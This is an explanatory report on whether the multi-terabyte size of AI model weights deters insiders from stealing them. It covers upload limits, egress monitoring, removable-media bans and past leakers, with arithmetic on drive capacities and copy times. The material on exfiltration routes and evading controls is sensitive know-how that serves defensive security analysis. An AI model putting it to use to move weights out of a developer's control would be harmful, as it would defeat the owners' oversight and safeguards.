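# Does the file size of AI model weights stop insiders from taking them? Upload limits, egress monitoring and removable-media bans

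## Background: how large model weights are, who counts as an insider, and how data can leave

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is mostly a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training starts with more or less random values for these numbers and adjusts them on thousands of specialised chips until the model handles text well. The finished numbers are the model's weights. The weights and a little code that passes a user's words through them are enough to run the model.

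The most capable models have trillions of parameters, and their weights take up hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes. A company that owns such weights has to guard them against both outside hackers and insiders. Insiders are employees, contractors and partners' workers who have authorised access to the company's premises or systems. In security, exfiltration means moving data out of its owner's control without permission.

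RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts for its study of weight security, starts from the assumption that frontier models (the most capable of their time) are large and growing, which makes copying or stealing them "easier to monitor or prevent". Whether size makes theft by insiders easier to prevent depends on how big the files are, who the insiders are and how they can move data out.

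### Why a copy is enough

RAND focuses on weights rather than training data or source code because the weights are the product of all the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into the model. A rival building an equivalent model from scratch would need all three. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

Someone with a stolen copy needs only the computing power for inference (running the finished model) and the architecture, which is the layout that the numbers fit into. In 2024 RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words, with a thousand making about 750 words). RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights. It is far less information, more engineers need to know it, and one of them could memorize it. A thief might also work it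 out from the structure of the weights.

Running the largest models can take hardware that a lone employee is unlikely to have at home. Dell lists one compatible machine for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model from July 2026, and it is a server with NVIDIA's B300 data-centre chips. A company or a government could buy or rent one for a tiny fraction of what it would cost to train such a model.

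A developer cannot take back a leaked copy of a model's weights. It can change a leaked password or close the account of a customer who misuses a model, but neither step works on a copy running on someone else's machines, which also lacks the developer's filters and monitoring. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. RAND adds that once anyone can download a model, guarding particular copies of it has no further value. Nearly all defenses against theft therefore have to work before the copy is complete.

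### How large the files are

The size of a weights file follows from two quantities, the number of parameters and the number of bits that store each one. There are 8 bits in a byte, so:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 5.6 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per parameter, a common format for training and storing models (2.8 trillion × 16 ÷ 8 = 5.6 trillion bytes). It takes up 2.8 TB at 8 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits.

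Going from 16 bits to 4 is an example of quantisation, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits, much as one might round 3.14159 to 3.1. Rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate, but developers accept this because a smaller model needs less memory and so runs on fewer or cheaper chips. OpenAI gives this reason in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models whose weights the company gave away. OpenAI stored most of the parameters at 4.25 bits each, so the larger model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory.

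Open-weight models like these, which anyone may download, are the best evidence on file sizes because their parameter counts and download sizes are public. OpenAI gives both figures for its own model. The download sizes for three Chinese models come from the blog of Simon Willison, a software developer who logs new releases. He recorded the size of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (2025), DeepSeek's V4-Pro in *DeepSeek V4* (2026), and Kimi K3 in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

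| Model | Weights released | Parameters | Download | Bits per parameter in the download | Size if stored at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 116.8 billion | 65 GB | 4.5 | 234 GB |
| Kimi K2 Instruct (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 959 GB | 7.7 | 2 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 865 GB | 4.3 | 3.2 TB |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 4.5 | 5.6 TB |

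The parameter counts for the two largest models match those on their developers' own pages, where Moonshot AI gives 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek gives 1.6 trillion for V4-Pro. A file listing for K3 on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish their weights, also shows a total of 1.56 TB, split across 118 files, the largest of which are about 17 GB.

Kimi K3 is a 4-bit model, yet its download is 160 GB larger than the 1.4 TB that the formula gives at 4 bits. OpenAI's more detailed figures suggest two reasons. MXFP4, the 4-bit format that both companies use, takes 4.25 bits per parameter because each small block of numbers also needs a shared scaling factor. Developers also usually leave some parts of a model unrounded. In gpt-oss-120b, 114.71 billion parameters at 4.25 bits take up 60.9 GB. If the remaining 2.12 billion are at 16 bits, they add 4.2 GB, which brings the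 total to within a fraction of a per cent of the published size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also mixes formats, with most of its weights at 4 bits and the rest at 8, according to NVIDIA. About 4.5 bits per parameter is therefore a better figure than 4 for quickly estimating the size of a current "4-bit" model.

The size of the file depends on the model's total parameter count, not the smaller number of "activated" parameters also listed on these pages. Moonshot AI lists 104 billion activated parameters for Kimi K3, which would fill only 52 GB at 4 bits each. But K3, like the other models in the table, is a mixture of experts: most of its layers each contain 896 sub-networks, called experts, and use only 16 of them for any given token. The selection changes from one token to the next, so a working copy needs all of the experts.

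Quantisation has offset much of the growth in models. When Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, Willison thought it might be the largest open-weight model ever released. Its successor a year later has 2.8 times as many parameters, but the download is only 1.6 times as large. In between, Moonshot AI released another trillion-parameter model at 4 bits, which Willison covered in *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025). By the formula, such a model needs roughly 500 GB, about half of what K2 took up. Some developers have also not kept adding parameters. The French company Mistral released the weights of its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

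All this bears on theft because 16-bit figures are easy to quote and may overstate the load. If the developer already serves customers from a 4-bit version, the thief who takes that version gets the same model that the customers use, at about a quarter of the 16-bit size. Moonshot AI went further and trained K3 with the rounding in place from the fine-tuning stage onward, so that the model could adapt to it. The accuracy that rounding costs is, in such a case, a cost the developer has already paid. (Experimenters have squeezed weights further still, with larger losses.)

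Much less is known about the size of closed models, whose weights stay with the developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, refers to "multi-terabyte model weights" but gives neither a parameter count nor the number of bits per parameter. Elon Musk has said that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters each, which would take up 1.5 TB at 4 bits per parameter or 6 TB at 16. RAND's statement that GPT-4 took up terabytes is an estimate, which RAND traces to a podcast interview with an engineer from another company. A reasonable guess for the leading closed models at the end of 2026 is between one and ten terabytes, and the uncertainty about bits per parameter alone makes a fourfold difference.

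### Who counts as an insider

The experts RAND interviewed came close to consensus on insiders, whom most considered a significant source of risk that deserves significant effort. They disagreed about many other threats, especially those that only states can mount. The term "insider" covers people in very different positions, and the difference that matters here is their level of access.

Most people at an AI company have no access to the weights. A lawyer or a salesperson has a badge, a laptop and an account on the internal network, but to reach the weights they would have to get hold of someone else's permissions or exploit a flaw in the systems. They are much like an outside hacker, except that they start inside the network. The file's size becomes an obstacle only after they have gained access to the weights.

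Insiders also include the engineers and researchers who train, test and serve the models. They have legitimate reasons to work with the weights every day, though not necessarily to copy them. RAND points out that most uses do not require free read access to the full file, so a company can let its staff run and study a model through an interface that resists copying. The number of people who can read the raw weights therefore depends partly on how the developer designs its systems.

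A system administrator who isn't on the list of people allowed to read the weights may still be able to change that list. Administrators also maintain the logs and alarms meant to catch other insiders. Any control that consists of software settings can therefore be no stronger than the rule about who may change them.

The last group works for other companies. Anthropic sells access to its models directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it does not hire, vet or dismiss the people who run those companies' data centres. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to attack a model's weights includes vendors with access to information. Whether a particular technician at a partner company could read the weights depends on encryption and on contract terms, which outsiders mostly cannot see.

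Anthropic also defines "sophisticated insiders" by access. The term covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. It doesn't depend on technical skill, so an ordinary engineer with the right permissions qualifies. The company excludes these insiders from the threats its current protections are meant to stop.

An insider may also have outside help. RAND's list of attacks through people includes bribery, extortion and "candidate placement", in which an outside organisation gets its own recruit hired. In these cases the employee only has to supply access, because a company or a state provides the money, the storage and the hardware to run the model afterwards. This weakens the argument that size protects model weights because a single person would not know what to do with several terabytes of numbers.

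### Three routes out

Data can leave over the network, on something a person carries out, or through a copy the owner has deliberately placed elsewhere. File size matters differently on each route, and each route needs a different kind of control.

Egress is data leaving a defined boundary, such as a data centre or a secured group of servers. Defenders can set an upload limit, which caps how much data of any kind may cross the boundary in a given time. They can also monitor egress by inspecting or measuring outgoing data to detect what should not be leaving. File size matters most on the network, because a document of a few megabytes can go unnoticed in ordinary traffic, whereas 1.56 TB takes a noticeable time to send at any modest rate. Anthropic says its own limits are meant to make large-scale exfiltration slower and easier to detect. Nobody can set the limit at zero, because a model's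 answers to paying customers also have to leave the servers.

Removable media include discs, thumb drives, memory cards and portable drives. Employers can ban them, restrict which devices may connect to sensitive machines, and search people at the door. Size is a weaker obstacle on this route, since consumer portable drives can hold several terabytes. Keating's 2026 Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, describes OpenAI's delivery of the weights of o3, then one of its leading models, to Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, in May 2025. In the passage, which is quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a company representative arrived with armed guards and the weights in locked metal briefcases. OpenAI has not published o3's size, but the weights evidently fit on storage small enough to carry by hand.

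That delivery also created a copy of the third kind, an authorised copy held by another organisation. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) runs o3 on its supercomputer, Venado, on a classified network that researchers from several nuclear weapons laboratories share. Anthropic supplies models for national security work on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Every user there has a security clearance, but Anthropic does not currently monitor what they do with the models. A developer may also keep backups and test copies of its own, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as one way around a main security system.

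File size offers little protection once the owner has copied the weights to a second site. A thief there still has to get the data out, over a network or on a drive, but only has to get past that site's defences. Owners can reduce this risk by limiting how many copies exist, restricting where anyone can write a new one, and holding every site to the standard of the strictest. Anthropic, for example, has technical controls that prevent its weights from being written to storage outside its security perimeter.

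File size might make weights harder to leak than documents, because moving terabytes takes time, equipment and permissions that moving a folder of reports does not. Or it might only change the method, so that an insider who would have emailed a smaller file looks for a portable drive or a less guarded copy instead.

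## Case records: how insiders carried classified files out, and what removable-media bans changed

Insiders have carried classified files out of American government buildings many times, and that history is now part of the debate over who should build the most advanced AI. Some people want the US government to run the work, or at least guard it. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), wrote that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. They noted that a congressional commission had recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work). In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* makes the milder case that companies probably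 need government help to hold off state thieves, though that help carries its own risks.

### The argument from cleared leakers, and the reply from size

The Manhattan Project was one of the most tightly guarded programmes the United States had ever run, yet it led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Philip Tschirhart and Nick Stockton raise the same worry about AI in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). After describing thick walls, armed guards and computers cut off from outside networks, they conclude that people are the leakiest part of any such project. They treat this as a problem for a government AI programme to solve, not a reason to reject it, though opponents of such a programme can use the same evidence.

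Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden, Harold Martin, Joshua Schulte and Jack Teixeira, five of the best-known American leakers since 2010, all had security clearances. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes extending clearances, or background checks modelled on them, to AI researchers in sensitive roles, but these cases show that such vetting does not stop every insider.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, illustrated the risk with rough numbers in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). If 50 employees can read the weights and each has a 98% chance of not stealing them, the chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so a leak is more likely than not. The 98% is illustrative, and the calculation treats the 50 people as independent. Millions of Americans hold clearances and very few are known to have leaked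 on a large scale, so a 2% chance of theft looks far too high for an ordinary cleared employee. It seems more plausible for someone whom a foreign service has bribed or threatened over a file worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which is the situation Nevo has in mind.

Some argue that model weights are too large for an insider to take out the same way. In the most concrete version of this argument, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt proposed an upload limit so tight that a thief could not send the weights over the network in any useful time. He gave about a 25% chance that such a limit could, fairly cheaply, force a thief to defeat the building's physical security instead, for example by going in and taking the weights out on a thumb drive. A later proposal, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, says a limit gives defenders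 more time to notice and respond, because even an intruder who controls the whole system can't send data faster than the limit allows.

Both proposals deal with the network, but as far as the public record shows, all five leakers carried their material out of the building. Their cases therefore help show whether a person can physically remove that much data, a part of the size argument that an upload limit does not address.

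Manning, Snowden and Schulte all passed material to journalists or to WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if a model can help build weapons of mass destruction, publishing its weights could be worse than losing them to a rival state, because publication puts them in everyone's hands for good. The paper describes security against a superpower as implausible but calls for enough to stop terrorists and insiders who believe in unrestricted access to technology.

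### Manning and Snowden: large counts, small files

Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq. The charges against her listed databases with more than 380,000 records on the war there, more than 90,000 on Afghanistan, more than 250,000 State Department cables and about 700 records on detainees at Guantánamo Bay. She copied material onto rewritable CDs in early 2010. Her workstation could write discs, and music CDs were common in the secure room where she worked.

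Text takes up little space, so a count of documents is a poor guide to the size of a leak. The Guardian, which published many of the cables, described the whole set as 1.6 GB, which would fit on three CDs. The download for Kimi K3 is 1.56 TB, nearly a thousand times as large, so Manning's case is weak evidence about whether anyone could remove a model.

The case of Snowden, a contractor who worked as a systems administrator at the National Security Agency (NSA), has the same difficulty in a worse form. In 2016 the House intelligence committee said he took more than 1.5 million documents. Snowden has said the true number is far lower, and that officials counted files he had merely come across. Journalists received only part of what he took. American officials said in 2013 that he used thumb drives, but in his memoir he describes small memory cards.

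The official accounts give the number of documents Snowden took but not their total size. If the committee's count is right and the average document was 100 kilobytes, he took 150 GB. If the average was one megabyte, he took 1.5 TB, almost exactly the size of Kimi K3. Nobody outside the investigation can tell which figure is closer without knowing the average file size, and Snowden's own lower count would reduce both. He may have removed a terabyte, but the public evidence doesn't establish that.

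### Martin: fifty terabytes over twenty years

Harold Martin's case involved the largest reported volume of the five. He worked for seven government contracting companies and had access to classified information from 1996. In the *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016), U.S. prosecutors wrote that investigators had seized devices holding "conservatively, fifty terabytes of information", including computers, external hard drives, optical discs and thumb drives, as well as six boxes of paper. Some of the marked documents lay in the open in his home office, or in the back seat and boot of his car.

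Fifty terabytes would hold 32 copies of Kimi K3, but the figure covers everything on Martin's devices, and some of that must have been his own software, coursework and personal files. When prosecutors filed the papers, the government still had to review the data for its source and classification. They were also asking a judge to keep him in custody, so they had no reason to give a low figure. They did expect much of the material to turn out to be national defence information, and in 2019 Martin pleaded guilty to retaining such information.

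The case would count as terabyte-scale removal if only 2% of the 50 TB were stolen. Martin likely took that much, given the prosecutors' expectation and his admission that he had regularly taken documents and digital files over many years. This isn't certain, because classified material can be highly sensitive and still take up little space.

A better objection to treating Martin as a precedent is the time involved. The stolen material was dated from 1996 to 2016. Spread evenly over 20 years, even the full 50 TB comes to about 7 GB a day, and at that pace Kimi K3 would take nearly eight months to remove. Slow theft suits documents because each one is useful by itself, whereas someone stealing a model generally needs most or all of it. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* also says that frontier models lose their commercial value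 within months as newer ones appear, so a thief who wants money would be carrying out an old model by the end. But a thief who wants to misuse the model might not care about its age, and the capacity of an external drive would not have forced Martin to go so slowly.

Vetting and training hadn't stopped him. He had held a Top Secret clearance for many years, signed several non-disclosure agreements, and taken courses on handling secrets, one of which included the warning that "it takes just one person to undo it all".

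### Schulte: the case that bears most closely on size

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began to publish documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, who had been a CIA software developer, of stealing them. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), which prosecutors used as evidence at his trial, estimated that an employee had stolen between 180 GB and 34 TB of data in spring 2016.

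The top of that range is about 190 times the bottom. The task force said it could not be more precise because the network, which developers used to build the tools, had no monitoring of user activity and no thorough audit of its servers. Without monitoring, a large transfer is no easier to spot than a small one. Users also shared administrator passwords and had indefinite access to old data, and there were "no effective removable media controls". All this complied with the agency's own requirements at the time. The CIA noticed nothing for about a year, until WikiLeaks announced what it had.

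Trial evidence narrows the range a little. According to an account in Schneier on Security's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*, Schulte had put outside CDs and thumb drives into his workstation and copied a months-old backup file. He later tried to confirm that 1 TB of data had transferred properly. If that terabyte was the stolen data, it is the best evidence in the five cases that an insider removed a large amount of data quickly. ITPro's *CIA Vault 7 leak blamed on "woefully lax" attitude to cyber security* reported his lawyers' argument that security was so poor that hundreds of employees or contractors might have had access to the same information.

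Schulte copied a backup file, a kind of extra copy that RAND lists as one way around a main security system.

The task force also provided the only official evidence in these cases that size protected anything. The developers' network held a folder called Gold, several terabytes in size, with the final versions of all the tools and their source code. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have Gold, because the folder was better protected, because WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools although Gold held newer ones that were easier to exploit, and because the folder's size "made it harder to export".

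This weakly supports the size argument. Size was one of three reasons, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the better protection. The task force also based its inference about what was stolen on what WikiLeaks had chosen to publish. Size was not much of a physical obstacle either. A portable hard drive of 2016 could write roughly 100 MB per second, so copying 3 TB would take a little over eight hours. That is long enough to put off someone who fears being watched, although nobody was in fact monitoring this network.

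### Teixeira: paper

Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, looked after computer systems at an intelligence unit. In 2022 and 2023 he shared classified material with an online chat group. At first he typed out what he had read, and later he took printed documents home and photographed them. Press accounts put the number of photographs in the hundreds.

His leak did serious harm with almost no data, and a ban on thumb drives doesn't stop people from printing files. But paper is one medium on which a model's size does prevent theft. The U.S. government estimated in Martin's case that a gigabyte was about 10,000 pages of text and images. At that rate, Kimi K3 would fill more than 15 million pages. The CIA task force's conversion, for plain Word documents, gives about 100 million.

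All five people had authorised access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats such access as what makes insider risk possible, and cites Manning and Martin among its examples. The cases differ in most other respects.

| Person and employer | Material | Volume | Medium | Media controls at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning, US Army, 2010 | War records, diplomatic cables, detainee files | About 1.6 GB for the cables | Rewritable CDs | Restrictions on flash drives; her workstation could write discs |
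| Snowden, NSA contractor, 2013 | More than 1.5 million documents by the House committee's count; Snowden says far fewer | No official figure in bytes | Thumb drives according to officials; memory cards according to Snowden | A ban with exceptions, including for administrators |
| Martin, contractor at several agencies, 1996–2016 | Classified documents and digital files | About 50 TB on seized devices, not yet reviewed; six boxes of paper | Devices seized: computers, external drives, discs, thumb drives | Defense Department bans covered the later years |
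| Schulte, CIA, 2016 | Hacking tools and related documents | 180 GB to 34 TB | Trial evidence of outside CDs and thumb drives | No effective controls on the developers' network |
| Teixeira, Air National Guard, 2022–23 | Intelligence documents | Hundreds of photographs, by press counts | Typed text, paper, photographs | Limits on removable media; no monitoring of print jobs |

Insiders have very probably removed data on the scale of a terabyte at least twice, but the amount is uncertain in both cases. The 50 TB is an upper bound on what Martin took, and the CIA's range for Schulte begins well below a terabyte. The record contains no known case in which someone carried out several terabytes of data that were useless unless complete, from a system whose owner was measuring transfers.

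### From a stack of discs to one memory card

CDs, which Manning used, would be impractical for copying a modern model. A CD holds 700 MB, so 2 TB, somewhat more than the size of Kimi K3, would fill about 2,860 of them, a stack over three metres tall. At five minutes a disc, writing them all would take about ten days without a break.

The same 2 TB now fits on one memory card the size of a fingernail, or on a drive that goes in a shirt pocket. Copying time is simply size divided by speed:

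2,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per second = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes

Good portable solid-state drives reach roughly that speed over a modern USB connection, if the source machine can read the file that fast. Memory cards are the easiest to hide, but they are much slower and have to stay plugged in longer. At 100 MB per second, copying 2 TB to a card takes five and a half hours. To copy a 10 TB closed model, the top of the likely range, a thief needs two 8 TB drives and nearly three hours, or five cards and more than a day.

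Comparing CDs with a modern memory card exaggerates how much portable storage has changed since 2010. Pocket hard drives of 1 TB or more were already on sale then, but copying to them was slow. Over the USB connections most computers had, at around 30 MB per second, 2 TB would have taken more than 18 hours. Since 2010, the largest memory cards have grown about thirtyfold, from 64 GB to 2 TB, while pocket drives have grown much less.

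Models have grown faster than pocket-sized storage in recent years. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, which take up 350 GB at 16 bits each. Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits, 16 times as much. Over the six years between the two models, the largest memory cards only doubled, from 1 TB to 2 TB, and pocket solid-state drives went from about 2 TB to 8 TB.

Quantisation undoes most of that. The version of K3 that Moonshot AI distributes is only about four and a half times the size of GPT-3 at 16 bits, so model size has grown at about the same rate as the capacity of a pocket drive. A model too large for one drive can be split across two, and OpenAI's own couriers took the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in briefcases. For size alone to stop a person with a rucksack, models would have to grow by perhaps another factor of ten while storage capacity stayed the same.

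Protecting weights from theft by removable drive therefore depends on keeping the drive away from the file. Tschirhart and Stockton write in AI Frontiers that weights may run to terabytes, but copying them would be trivial for anyone with unthrottled access.

### The Pentagon's bans and their exceptions

The US Defense Department has the longest public record of restricting removable drives. Its first ban was meant to keep malware out. In 2008 a worm called agent.btz spread through the department's networks, including classified ones, after someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East. That November, US Strategic Command suspended the use of thumb drives and other flash media.

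In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Nevo describes how malicious software generally gets into an isolated network. It copies itself from an ordinary computer to a USB stick, enters the network when somebody plugs the stick in, and can copy data onto the next stick that somebody takes out. This works because isolated networks still need software updates, and USB sticks are the most common way to deliver them. A total ban would therefore interfere with necessary work. In February 2010 the department allowed flash media again for essential missions, provided the government owned and had approved the devices.

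Manning was copying files onto CDs around that time. Her leak led to the second ban, at the end of 2010, which was aimed at files leaving the network. Commanders ordered staff to stop using removable media on the department's Secret-level network, and technicians began disabling its computers' ability to write to such media.

In March 2011, department officials told a Senate committee that about 12% of the machines on that network could still write to removable media, for operational reasons. They said those machines were under strict controls, such as designated stations where two people had to be involved. The 12% figure is of little use for judging the risk without knowing whether any user could reach those machines or only a few supervised people could.

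The people a ban most needs to cover often have the best case for an exemption, as the Snowden case showed two years later. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had restricted thumb drives, but administrators could get permission to use them because moving data was part of their job.

The NSA tightened its rules again. Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer after the Snowden leaks, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to recognise trusted insiders as a real threat. The agency began requiring two authorised people to approve decisions about sensitive data and high-risk tasks. It also monitored staff for abnormal behaviour and ran independent audits.

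In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general examined some of the NSA's reforms and found several incomplete. The agency had only partly introduced two-person access to data centres and machine rooms. It had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or the number authorised to transfer data using removable media. The removable-media shortfall matters more here, because the group exempt from the ban was still too large three years after one of its members caused the leak.

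Martin's case covers the entire period. The U.S. government's filing dates his material up to 2016, so he was still removing documents after both bans and the reforms that followed Snowden. Some of the material was on paper, and the filing doesn't give the date he copied each digital file, so it can't show that he took electronic data despite a working ban.

The Defense Department's orders did not bind the CIA, which is outside the department. The task force that examined Schulte's theft wrote that the CIA had moved too slowly to install safeguards it knew were necessary after breaches at other agencies. The main office network had these safeguards, but the developers' network, which the agency's central technology managers did not run, lacked them. AI companies are similarly divided between office systems that a security department manages and research clusters that engineers build for themselves,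 and the weights are on the clusters.

Later reviews found similar failures. In 2018 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that officials at sites holding technical information about missile defence had not consistently protected and monitored classified data on removable media. After the Teixeira leak, the Air Force's inspector general found that his unit had no controls to monitor print jobs, and that night-shift staff could print in volume without supervision. A department-wide review in 2023 led Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to order closer accounting for Top Secret material and plans for equipment to detect electronic devices in secure rooms.

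The cases suggest that bans stop the people they cover from using removable media, and that insiders turn to whatever methods remain. Manning used discs, which the first ban had not removed from her workplace. Snowden was in a group with exemptions, Schulte worked on a network without effective controls, and Teixeira, an ordinary user under a mature ban, took paper. But five cases can't establish that the bans caused this pattern. People whom a ban deterred leave no court records, and Teixeira may never have wanted a thumb drive. The evidence about exemptions is firmer, because auditors looked for them and kept finding them.

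### In a data centre, and on a laptop

A removable-media ban is more likely to work in a data centre than in an intelligence office. Analysts read documents all day on a machine within arm's reach, whereas AI engineers work with a model remotely over a network and don't need to touch the server that holds it. The owner can therefore disable or physically block the ports, lock the racks and keep personal devices out of the building without slowing the research. Few staff need to read the raw weights, so the most burdensome rules would fall on small groups, as Nevo told AI Frontiers.

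Blocking ports and searching people at the exit can each stop thefts that the other would miss. A guard can find a portable drive but will probably miss a memory card the size of a fingernail, so blocked ports have to be the main barrier to cards. Blocked ports don't stop someone from removing a drive that is already in the server. The largest data-centre drives hold more than 120 TB, enough for dozens of copies of Kimi K3, but they are bulky enough for a search to find.

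Drives also fail, and the technicians who replace them need an exemption from a complete ban, as the administrators did in Snowden's case. The owner can keep the exemption small by destroying failed drives on site and sending technicians in pairs. Encryption also helps, as long as the technician who handles the drive has no access to the key. If the servers are cut off from the internet, the exemption grows again, because incoming updates and outgoing finished models usually travel on portable storage.

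A removable-media ban on staff laptops achieves much less. Companies can set laptops to refuse thumb drives, which stops some careless or impulsive copying. But an administrator can undo the setting, and employees take the laptops home every evening without anyone checking what is on them. Some current laptops also come with 8 TB of internal storage, five times what Kimi K3 needs, so an employee who can get the weights onto one doesn't need a thumb drive. The company has to stop the copying earlier, at the connection between the servers and the office network.

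## Case records: what insiders have taken from AI companies

Model weights have leaked twice from leading AI developers, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, so the leakers did not have to get a large file past the developer's own defences. The other known cases, at Google, xAI and OpenAI, involve documents, source code and conversations, which take up far less space than a model. The Google case ended in a conviction, while the other two remain allegations.

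### LLaMA and Miqu: weights the developers had already handed out

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a noncommercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download all four models over BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders share pieces of a file with one another. Meta has not publicly named the leaker, who may have been an approved researcher or someone who got the files from one.

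The four leaked LLaMA models have about 117 billion parameters in total, which take up roughly 235 GB at 16 bits per parameter. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second could send them in about 26 hours, and with BitTorrent the leaker needs to send only one full copy. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but they kept circulating. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, so the leak probably harmed Meta less than it would have harmed a company that sells access to a closed model.

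Nevo's arithmetic about 50 employees also applies to outside recipients. Every approved researcher had a complete copy of the weights on a machine that Meta didn't run, so one careless or defiant person was enough to leak them.

The Mistral leak involved fewer recipients and a smaller file. In January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Users soon noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral then offered only as a paid service. A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised copy of an old model. He said Mistral had built the model on Llama 2 and distributed it "quite openly". No court has examined his account.

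The account posted only quantised versions, in which the weights are rounded to take up less space. The largest was about 49 GB, against roughly 140 GB for the same model at 16 bits, so it would have fitted on a 64 GB thumb drive. Hobbyists still built new models from the leaked copy. Mensch said that Mistral had watermarked it with a hidden mark so that the company could recognise its own model. Mistral didn't insist on removal, and Mensch suggested that the uploader might consider crediting the company.

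A tight upload limit at Meta or Mistral would not have prevented the leaks, because each company had authorised the transfer that gave other people the weights. The leaks are good evidence about the danger of authorised copies, but we can learn very little from them about whether an insider could get weights out of a company that keeps them on its own servers.

### Linwei Ding at Google: two thousand pages in a year

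Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips in Google's AI data centres, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reported that prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000.

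While he was uploading the files, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and then began founding his own. According to the US Department of Justice, he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

The published accounts give page and file counts but no sizes in bytes. In Martin's case, the U.S. government used a rate of about 10,000 pages per gigabyte. At that rate, 2,000 pages are about 200 MB. Kimi K3 is nearly 8,000 times as large. Spread over a year, Ding's uploads would have averaged about half a megabyte a day, less than one phone photo. They also went to a cloud service that Google runs, so the destination alone was unlikely to look odd.

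According to the March 2024 indictment, Google detected a separate upload by Ding in early December 2023, and he told a company investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work. Google found the older uploads only later that month, about 19 months after the first one. Its logs contained evidence of them, but nobody had looked for it. Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026) reported that the company went through the logs after learning that Ding had presented himself in Beijing as a chief executive.

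In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyer argued at trial that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling as describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", though Google took 19 months to uncover it.

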